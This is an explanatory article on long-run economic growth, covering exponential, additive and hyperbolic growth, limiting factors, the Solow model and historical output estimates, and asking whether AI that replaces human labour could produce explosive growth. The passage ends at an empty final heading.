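# Exponential growth or limiting factors: long-run economic growth and what it implies for an AI-driven acceleration

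## Exponential growth, limiting factors and the terms of the question

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services people produce. The usual measure for the whole world is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP currently grows at about 3 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

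Economists disagree about what sets the pace of long-run growth. One view, which goes back to a model the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956, is that a modern economy normally grows at a steady percentage rate, driven by improving technology. Another view is that whichever essential input is scarcest at the time limits output, and growth changes pace when people find a way around the shortage. The main historical candidates for this input are land, mechanical power and human labour. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because human labour may be the scarcest input today, and machines that could do human work would remove that shortage.

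### Output, growth rates and doubling times

If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2.00 each one year and 100 loaves at $2.10 the next, its revenue rises by 5 percent but its real output stays the same. Statisticians adjust for such price changes when they measure a whole economy's real output. From here on, "output" means real output.

Output per person is total output divided by population. For small changes, the growth rates of output per person and population add up to the growth rate of total output, so if output per person rises by 2 percent and population by 1 percent, total output rises by about 3 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) points out that output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900. World output has grown faster, because population has risen and poorer countries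 have been catching up.

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. The number of years an economy takes to double is about 70 divided by its percentage growth rate, which gives 35 years at 2 percent and 10 years at 7 percent. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693.) The rule is less accurate at high rates, and at 30 percent it gives 2.3 years when the exact answer is 2.6.

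Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in income. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. That multiplies income by about 20. Growth of 3 percent would have multiplied it by 84.

### Four shapes of growth

Take an economy that produces 100 units and let it grow for four periods under four different rules.

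| Shape | Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Growth in period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Add 50 each period | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 20% |
| Exponential | Add 50% each period | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 50% |
| Super-exponential | Add 50%, then 75%, 100%, 125% | 100 | 150 | 263 | 525 | 1,181 | 125% |
| Levelling off | Close half the gap to 200 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 194 | 3% |

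Additive growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling because the same amount is added to a growing total. Exponential growth holds the percentage rate constant. In super-exponential growth the rate itself rises. When growth levels off, the rate falls towards zero and output approaches a ceiling.

All four economies stand at 150 after one period, so a short run of data is not enough to distinguish them. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) estimate that, with a known starting trend of 2 percent a year and measurement noise of 1 percent, additive and exponential forecasts take about ten years to differ by two standard deviations. In practice, nobody knows the trend in advance and it can shift, so distinguishing the two takes longer.

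In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) studies total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured inputs do not account for, which economists usually read as technology and efficiency. With US TFP in 1947 set to 1, Philippon finds that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent growth at the start, but only 1.25 percent once TFP had doubled after 40 years. Output per worker curves upwards even when TFP rises in a straight line, because firms also accumulate machines. Philippon therefore predicts that yearly gains in living standards will keep getting larger while growth rates fall towards zero.

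### Production functions and their inputs

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labour. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output. Doubling only one input normally less than doubles output, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same.

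In a hypothetical economy that only weaves cloth, every loom needs one weaver and every weaver needs one loom. With 100 looms and 100 weavers, it makes 100 units of cloth. Another 100 looms would add no output, because nobody would be free to run them. Real economies are more flexible, and how easily one input can replace another matters a great deal, but the extreme case makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

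An input is essential if output falls to zero without it. The limiting factor is the essential input whose scarcity holds output down. Looms and weavers are both essential here, but only the weavers are a limiting factor. Air is also essential, because weavers need it, but it doesn't limit output because it isn't scarce.

Inputs also differ in how their supply responds to growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calls an input accumulable if people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. Looms are accumulable because part of this year's output can pay for next year's looms. Land is close to fixed. Human labour today falls between the two, since the workforce can grow, but an economy that invests twice as much does not get twice as many people. Davidson argues that labour was in effect accumulable before about 1880, because extra output supported extra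 people, and that this link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Whether an input is accumulable can therefore change with behaviour and technology.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

People who call growth "bounded" or "limited" may have any of three quite different claims in mind.

A level ceiling is a maximum output that the economy can never exceed. The clearest arguments for one come from physics. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, repeats a calculation that if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, as it did over the past century, waste heat would boil the surface of the Earth within 400 years, even if every source of energy were clean. This limits energy use. It limits output only if there is also a limit to how much value people can get from a unit of energy, though it would be odd if there were none. How soon the economy would reach such a ceiling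 depends heavily on the growth rate. Growth of 2.3 percent a year for 400 years is roughly a 9,000-fold increase. At 30 percent a year, the same increase takes 35 years.

A rate ceiling limits how fast output can grow but not how large it can become. Suppose there are 100 weavers with one loom each, and the number of weavers rises by 2 percent a year while investors expand the stock of looms by 10 percent. After 35 years there are 200 weavers and about 2,800 looms. Output has only doubled, in line with the number of weavers, and about 2,600 looms stand idle. Sensible investors would have slowed down long before then, until the stock of looms also grew at 2 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2020), a survey of economic models, gives the general result that when inputs are poor substitutes and grow at different speeds, output growth converges on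 the growth rate of the slowest.

The weaving economy is held back by its scarcest input every year, yet it grows exponentially, and it can do so without more people. If better looms let each weaver mind 2 percent more of them every year, 100 weavers do the work of 102 the next year and of 200 after 35 years. Output rises at the same rate, provided that investors supply the looms. The Solow model produces steady growth in essentially this way. Its "effective labour", the number of workers multiplied by what technology allows each of them to do, grows at a constant rate. Firms also have a good reason to keep improving that technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of their survey, explain that machines accumulate along with output but people do not, so the most profitable technology tends to be the kind that lets each worker do more.

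Output follows the same pattern of growth as whatever limits it. If effective labour is the limit and rises by a constant amount each year, output growth is additive; if effective labour stops rising, the limit on output's growth rate becomes a limit on its level. Believers in exponential growth and believers in limiting factors can therefore agree about the whole of the last century but disagree about the future. The usual exponential forecast extends the recent growth rate of effective labour, while someone who thinks in terms of limiting factors asks whether labour will remain the limit.

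A temporary ceiling lasts until somebody finds a substitute for the scarce input. If an inventor builds a machine that tends looms unaided, the supply of weavers no longer limits output. Output can then grow as fast as investors can build looms and machines to tend them, until something else runs short. Trammell and Korinek (2020) mention land and energy as inputs that have not recently been important constraints but could become so. People living under a ceiling can't tell whether it is temporary or permanent, which is a reason for caution about extending any trend, fast or slow.

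### Why replacing labour could change the growth rate

Technology can raise output in two ways that are easy to confuse. A level effect raises output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect changes the growth rate.

An economy that again starts with 100 units of cloth and grows 2 percent a year produces 149 units after 20 years. If a new device lets each weaver mind twice as many looms, output doubles once the extra looms are in place and reaches 297 units after 20 years. That large gain equals 35 years of ordinary growth, but people are still the limiting factor and growth is still 2 percent.

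Suppose instead that machines replace the weavers completely. Investment can now increase every input, and the growth rate depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. If each machine makes enough output in a year to pay for 0.3 of another, and the economy invests half of what it produces, the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year (ignoring wear and tear). Output grows at the same rate, rising from 100 to 1,637 after 20 years. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but Trammell and Korinek (2023) show more generally that when machines can fully replace labour in production, reinvestment alone sustains exponential growth, even if technology never improves again.

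AI matters to growth theory because it might do to human labour what the imaginary machine does to the weavers. An AI system that does a person's job runs on computers, and output can pay for more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for much faster growth on labour becoming accumulable in this way.

It is harder to say how much labour AI would have to replace for growth to explode. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and machines can do only some of them, scarce human labour still limits growth and growth rates do not explode. Automating more tasks then works like the device that helps each weaver mind more looms. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access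 to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody must still decide what to compute. If he is right, AI could take over a large part of human work without changing the growth rate much, until few weak links remain.

### Explosive growth and growth explosions

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Over a decade, the world economy would grow by 36 percent at 3.1 percent a year, and to almost 14 times its starting size at 30 percent a year.

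Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition to exclude recoveries by requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rebounded to 84 the next year, that year's growth would be 40 percent, but it would not qualify as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak.

The 30 percent threshold for explosive growth specifies how fast an economy grows, but not whether its growth rate stays constant or changes. An economy that grew at a constant 35 percent would be growing both explosively and exponentially. Trammell and Korinek (2020) adopt two terms from Aghion and colleagues for growth that keeps accelerating.

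In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. For example, the growth rate might double every 25 years, from 3 percent to 6, 12 and 24. Aghion and colleagues derive this pattern from a model in which machines perform every task in producing goods and technology improves at a steady pace. Better technology lets machines produce new machines faster, so the growth rate rises.

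In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, if the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, output first doubles after 16.7 years. The growth rate is then 6 percent, so the second doubling takes 8.3 years and the third 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years. Mathematicians call such a path hyperbolic.

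Trammell and Korinek (2020) say that infinite output is physically impossible and that even exponential growth cannot last forever. They treat both types of growth explosion as benchmarks that an economy might resemble for a time, until land, energy or some other limiting factor slows it down. Neither label specifies how soon growth would become dramatic. A growth rate that began at 3 percent and doubled once a century would count as a Type I explosion, but it would take about 330 years to reach 30 percent.

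## World output over the past 12,000 years

The world produced about $1.6 billion of goods and services a year in 10,000 BCE and about $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Output doubled between 15 and 16 times over that period. The recent doublings took far less time than the early ones, so no constant growth rate fits the whole period.

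Economists disagree about how growth sped up. The growth rate may have risen gradually as the economy got larger, in which case further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Or it may have jumped a couple of times, when farming and industry arrived, and stayed roughly level in between. The answer depends heavily on estimates of ancient output, which are very rough.

### How the estimates are made

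In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) calculates world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income. For population up to 1400, Roodman relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison also estimated average incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong in at least one case, because it implies that average world income fell from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

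Direct measurements before about 1500 are rare. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, and records of wages and prices, including some from work on Chartres Cathedral, cover French incomes well from 1280. Elsewhere, scholars rely on indirect evidence, such as how many people a given kind of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early figures, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but later authors often copied or adjusted earlier figures, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

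Before industrialisation, an error in population is nearly the same as an error in output, because output per person changed relatively little. In Roodman's series, population rises 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while output per person less than doubles, from $400 to $712. The modern figures have a different weakness, since medieval goods are hard to compare with modern ones. The economist Brad De Long, who built a series going back a million years, added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because products had been improving before 1800 too, and nobody can say by how much.

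### Fifteen doublings

Interpolating between Roodman's estimates gives an approximate date for each doubling since 10,000 BCE.

| Output reached (billions of 1990 dollars) | Approximate date | Years taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3850 BCE | 6,000 |
| 6.4 | 2900 BCE | 1,000 |
| 13 | 1850 BCE | 1,000 |
| 26 | 900 BCE | 1,000 |
| 51 | 400 BCE | 500 |
| 102 | 800 CE | 1,200 |
| 205 | 1400 | 600 |
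| 410 | 1706 | 300 |
| 819 | 1832 | 126 |
| 1,638 | 1888 | 56 |
| 3,277 | 1921 | 33 |
| 6,554 | 1954 | 33 |
| 13,107 | 1969 | 15 |
| 26,214 | 1989 | 20 |
| 52,429 | 2010 | 21 |

Eight of the fifteen doublings ended after 1700. Doublings have clearly tended to get shorter, but not steadily. The doubling that ended around 800 CE took more than twice as long as the one before it, and the two most recent doublings both took longer than the one that ended in 1969.

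### Hanson's three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treats this history as a few long stretches of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. Each mode has its own fixed doubling time, and once in a long while a faster mode takes over.

Hanson's simplest version adds the modes together. A faster-growing mode eventually makes up most of the total, however small it starts, so total growth looks constant for a long time and then shifts to a higher rate. Four modes fit De Long's series (using different population figures before 10,000 BCE) with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable kind of economy, and seems to be needed only because industry took over more gradually than a simple sum allows.

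Hanson therefore prefers to combine an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), in which the power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, with weights x^a and y^a. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. When the new mode is twice as large as the old one, farming gets 84 percent of the weight but industry gets only 52 percent. This means that farming displaced hunting quickly, while industry has been taking over slowly. This version needs only three modes: hunting, which doubles every 224,000 years; farming, which doubles every 909 years; and industry, which doubles every 6.3 years.

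World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson argues that this is because the industrial transition was still under way, with industry drawing level with farming only in 2020. By then, growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at 5 to 6 percent a year, and still rising. In Roodman's series, output grew by 2.9 percent in 2019. Adjusting for better products, as De Long does, would add less than one percentage point, so growth has fallen well short of the fitted model.

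Hanson also extrapolates to a fourth mode. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If the next mode brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson calls this estimate remarkably precise, but most of the precision comes from the choice of formula. The simple sum of four modes gives doubling times for the next mode from about 18 days to 4 years. The extrapolation also rests on only two transitions in human history, plus a third speed-up that Hanson gets by counting the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode.

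### Roodman's accelerating economy

Roodman replaces the separate modes with a single equation, dY/dt = sY^(1+B). Y is gross world product, dY/dt is its yearly increase, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B.

If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people and more output lead to more new ideas. Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling took 1,000 years, the next would take about 680, then 470, then 320. Output would reach infinity after about 3,150 years, which is a Type II growth explosion. Any positive B produces such an explosion, although a smaller B makes it take longer.

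Roodman also adds a constant for depreciation to the growth rate, and a random shock at every instant to represent the accidents of history. In this model, a shock such as a lucky invention has a lasting effect because it makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster. When Roodman simulates twenty alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one, but in others it has still not exploded by 5000 CE.

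Roodman fits the model by choosing the parameter values that make the actual series most probable, predicting each observation from the previous one. A constant growth rate fits so much worse that a statistical test rejects it. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This probability assumes that the equation is exactly right, so it is not a sensible estimate for the real world. With other choices of data, the median date ranges from 2041 to 2073. The estimate of B is more stable. Scaling the ancient figures up or down by their full margin of error only moves it between 0.49 and 0.62, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973 with a curve that corresponds to a B of 0.5.

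The model fits poorly in the two periods that matter most for the argument. When Roodman fits it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around an old trend.

Since about 1960 the model has erred in the other direction, predicting that growth would nearly triple when it actually fell. With Roodman's preferred parameters and no shocks, the equation gives growth of 2.2 percent a year at 1960's level of output, 4.1 percent at 1990's and 6.0 percent at 2010's. Actual growth averaged 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 3.1 percent in the 1990s and 3.6 percent from 2010 to 2019. The slowdown has also moved the predicted explosion later. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, the median date is 2031, and adding the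 next 19 years of data moves it back by 16 years.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. In one simulation, Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, and the explosion in output turns into a collapse as the resources run out. Roodman thinks long-run growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could rise or fall sharply.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

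The same equation has already produced a famous failed forecast. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

They were partly joking. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that von Foerster chose the day because it was his birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to restrain population well before the date, according to Rocha (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*). But the curve was serious work, and it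 predicted world population well for three decades.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the fitted formula as population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the year. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, compared with an actual 6.1 billion, and about 23 billion for 2019, compared with 7.6 billion. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the formula had population doubling every six months.

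Population growth fell below the formula's prediction before the population level did. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then declined because women were having fewer children. In 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 percent, but actual growth was about 1.6 percent. The forecast level still looked very accurate that year only because population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and slower afterwards. Tests of Roodman's model, or any other model of acceleration, should therefore examine growth rates as well as how closely the curve fits the level of output.

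The predicted date of an explosion also depends a good deal on which years the forecaster uses. Hanson's best hyperbolic curve for world output reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates De Long's series from several starting points. Growth between about 500 and 1000 CE implies an explosion around 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 implies one in the later twentieth century.

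None of this shows that growth can't accelerate again. Population departed from the curve because families changed their behaviour, which the curve didn't account for. A forecast of steady growth has the same weakness if it doesn't account for what keeps growth steady.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data cannot support a law of acceleration. He disputes the hypothesis, from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before that.

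As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even if the figures are right, they show little. When Garfinkel fits an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the plausible range for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with exponential growth, but its top is close to Roodman's 0.55, so they are not strong evidence against acceleration either. Garfinkel also looks at radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which researchers use as a proxy for population. These show separate surges in different regions, apparently around the time each took up intensive farming, but he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the dates are practically uninformative on this question.

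Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, concedes much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agrees that the inference about growth before 1500 depends on the population in the year 1, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 there would undo it. Roodman's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. If population had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did from then to 1500, it would have risen about 600-fold over those first 10,000 years. The figures show only a 42-fold rise, so growth must have sped up. But if the true population in the year 1 was 252 million, the same calculation gives a 40-fold rise, against 63-fold in the corrected figures, and the acceleration disappears. That correction is well within HYDE's margin of error.

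Christiano still prefers gradual acceleration. He argues that a model with three separate exponentials should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters, yet it fits poorly after 1500, when the data are best and growth rose more or less continuously. Garfinkel replies that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. He adds that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are still partly guesswork, and that the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes gave population a one-off boost in that period. He also doubts that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial societies, which differed in their energy sources, institutions and ways of developing new techniques.

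Roodman's main objection in the same discussion is that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1. Growth accelerates to infinity for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out acceleration. Garfinkel accepts this point. Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data before 1500, but the practical difference is smaller than it first appears. Garfinkel thinks that someone who believed in two past jumps and knew nothing else should put the chance of another jump above 50 percent, and Christiano sums up his own reading of history as "maybe, maybe not". Believing in jumps mainly removes any reason to expect the next acceleration on a particular date.

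### Why growth was once close to zero

People need a minimum amount of food and shelter to survive, so average income can never have been far below subsistence for long. This limits how fast income can have grown in the past, and the argument doesn't require census data. The economist Benjamin Jones makes it in a review of Davidson's report on explosive growth, drawing on a 1997 paper by Lant Pritchett.

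Average world income in 1870 was about $884 in Roodman's series. If it had been growing at 2 percent a year until then, it would have been at the $400 subsistence level in 1830 and at about $80 in 1750, when everyone would have starved. Growth in output per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history. Even large errors in the income figures would not change this conclusion, because they would shift the dates by only some decades. But it cannot settle the dispute between Garfinkel and Christiano, since it is consistent with growth that either rose gradually or jumped from almost nothing.

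The estimate of early growth affects what people may infer from past accelerations. Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent has some precedent. Jones replies that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points, about three, hardly depends on the starting point, and by that measure a jump to 30 percent has no precedent.

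Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth, because growth had never risen by more than a fraction of a percentage point. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which rules out absurdly low starting points. His example is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth just because it is unprecedented, but a much weaker reason to expect it, because the historical record contains too few accelerations to show whether growth rates tend to rise by a constant multiple.

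## The Solow model and steady growth since industrialisation

Over the past 150 years, growth in the richest economies has been much steadier than growth in world output over the longer record. Solow's model, published in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), is still the standard account of how an economy can grow at a constant rate. According to *Trevor Swan And The Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2008), the Australian economist Trevor Swan developed the same model independently and published it ten months later.

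Earlier growth theory, by the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital and labour. Steady growth in such an economy requires people to save exactly the right amount. If they save slightly too little, unemployment keeps growing, and if they save slightly too much, machines pile up unused. Solow removed this instability by letting firms in his model vary the mix of machines and workers.

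### How the model works

The model has two equations. The first is a production function:

Y = K^α(AL)^(1−α)

Y, K and L are again output, capital and the number of workers. A is the level of technology, so AL is effective labour. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 1/3, doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both capital and effective labour doubles output.

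The second equation describes how capital changes over a year:

change in K = sY − δK

People save and invest a share s of output, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out. The number of workers grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g.

Suppose α = 1/3, s = 0.2, δ = 0.05, n = 0.01 and g = 0.02. The table compares three economies with the same effective labour but different amounts of capital.

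| Capital | Output | Saving | Wear | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 79 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| 250 | 100 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 126 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The economy with 250 units of capital is in balance. Its capital and effective labour both grow by 3 percent (for labour, 1 percent from extra workers and 2 percent from better technology), so output also grows by 3 percent and the economy stays in balance. With only 125 units, capital is scarce and productive, so it grows faster than effective labour. With 500 units, replacing worn-out machines takes up nearly all the saving, so capital grows more slowly than effective labour, which catches up.

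All three economies therefore approach the same balanced growth path. On this path, total output grows at n + g, or 3 percent a year, and output per person grows at g, or 2 percent. The ratio of capital to output is constant, so capital also grows at n + g. Dividing the second equation by K gives capital's growth rate as sY/K − δ, and setting this equal to n + g gives K/Y = s/(n + g + δ), which is 0.2/0.08, or 2.5.

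If people double their saving to 40 percent of output, the capital-output ratio eventually doubles to 5. Rearranging the production function gives Y/(AL) = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)). The exponent here is 1/2, so output per person ends up √2 times what it would have been, or about 41 percent higher. During the transition, growth in output per person jumps to 4.7 percent a year, falls to 2.9 percent after 13 years and then drifts back to 2 percent. Higher saving therefore greatly raises the level of output per person but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Because people now consume 60 percent of output instead of 80 percent, their consumption in the long run is only 6 percent higher than it would have been.

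### What the model assumes

The model explains why saving can't sustain growth in output per person, but it takes the 2 percent annual improvement in technology as given. In the basic model in Solow's paper, technology does not improve, and output per person stops growing. Solow then adds technology as a factor that multiplies output, which he calls "an especially easy kind of technological change", and assumes in his worked case that it grows exponentially. The model's exponential growth follows from that assumption. The model doesn't describe how researchers and firms produce new technology.

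Steady growth also requires that no other input runs short. Solow points out that if output is assumed to double when capital and labour double, then no scarce resource, such as land, can be fixed in supply. He thought this assumption reasonable as long as farmers could keep clearing wilderness at roughly constant cost.

The Solow model also makes an assumption about how easily machines can replace workers. In one of Solow's examples, machines replace workers fairly easily, and if people save enough, output per worker rises without limit even though technology never improves. So the model doesn't rule out faster growth if machines can replace human labour.

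### How well the model fits the record

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that any satisfactory model had to account for the "remarkable historical constancies" in the data (quoted in Smith 2019). Jones and Romer (2010) list the regularities that Kaldor published in 1961. Output per worker and capital per worker had grown at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to capital and labour had been stable.

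The balanced growth path reproduces all of these. In the example, capital per worker grows at 2 percent a year, capital stays at 2.5 times output, and its owners receive a third of income, a return of about 13 percent before depreciation. The stable income shares count less in the model's favour because they follow from the choice of production function. In a competitive economy with this function, capital's share always equals α.

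US output per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, which is consistent with a constant g, but many curves fit such a series well. Philippon fits both an exponential and a quadratic curve to about 130 years of US output per person, and the quadratic fits slightly better. The exponential misses the final value by about $8,000, or 13 percent. An error of that size is hard to see on the logarithmic scale that textbooks use.

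Some of Kaldor's regularities have also weakened. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) reports that growth in output per worker has slowed in the United States and Britain since the 1970s. Capital has risen relative to output in Britain, and labour's share of income has fallen in the United States since 1990.

### Growth accounting and the slowdown

In 1957 Solow turned the production function into a way of measuring technology. Growth accounting takes the growth of output and subtracts the part that extra capital and labour can explain:

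growth of TFP = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1−α) × growth of L

On the balanced growth path in the example, output grows by 3 percent. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of this and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1.33 for TFP. This is less than the 2 percent growth of A because A multiplies only labour, whereas TFP multiplies all of output.

Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work roughly doubled, and he attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to TFP and the rest to extra machinery per worker. Besides technology, TFP includes better schooling, better organisation and errors in the data. The method can also understate how much growth depends on technology. In the example, it attributes a third of the growth in output per person to capital, but the extra capital per worker would not have accumulated without better technology.

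More recent data show a clear slowdown. Philippon uses the economist John Fernald's estimates for the US private sector, which count better schooling as extra labour and so exclude it from TFP. TFP growth averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2019, but fell from around 2 percent in the early 1950s to about 0.5 percent after 2010. A model with a constant g cannot explain this decline. Economists can lower g whenever growth falls short, but then the model no longer predicts growth, which it was meant to explain.

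### The case for additive productivity growth

Philippon argues that there was nothing to explain, because TFP was never growing exponentially. In his simplest test, two hypothetical forecasters in 1983 have data from 1947 onwards. One fits an exponential to TFP and the other fits a straight line. Both curves fit the past about equally well, but by 2019 the exponential forecast is far too high and the linear one is close.

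He then repeats the exercise with forecasts from many different years, letting the estimated trend adjust as new data arrive. For US TFP between 1890 and 2019, the typical error of the ten-year forecasts is 8.6 percent of average TFP for the additive model and 10.7 percent for the exponential one. At twenty years, the errors are 14.5 and 20.9 percent. On average across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year errors are 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's.

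Jones and colleagues compare the two models more formally, using US data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942 to 1946. They let the yearly increment in the additive model and the percentage in the exponential model drift over time. At each date, both models use the data so far to produce a probability distribution for TFP ten years later, and a model scores well if it gave the actual outcome a high probability. They start with 90 percent confidence in the exponential model. Their confidence in the additive model stays near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rises to almost 100 percent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

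The date of the change helps explain why Solow chose an exponential. His data covered only 1909 to 1949, and growth sped up around 1930, midway through that period. The test by Jones and colleagues barely changes the starting probabilities when it is run on those years alone.

They also derive TFP forecasts from the ten-year productivity forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which start in 1992, and from projections by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Both sets are closer to the additive model, except for the Council's projections from 2017 to 2021, which were much more optimistic. Between 2010 and 2020, the additive model also predicted TFP better than the professionals did.

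Philippon also considers what would have happened if the electrification boom of the 1930s had arrived twenty years earlier. The exponential model implies that US output per hour would be about twice as high today, while the additive model implies that it would be about 15 percent higher. He finds the first figure implausible and concludes that "new ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". For example, a microscope may help researchers discover a medicine, but the medicine doesn't help anyone build a better microscope.

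### How strong the evidence is

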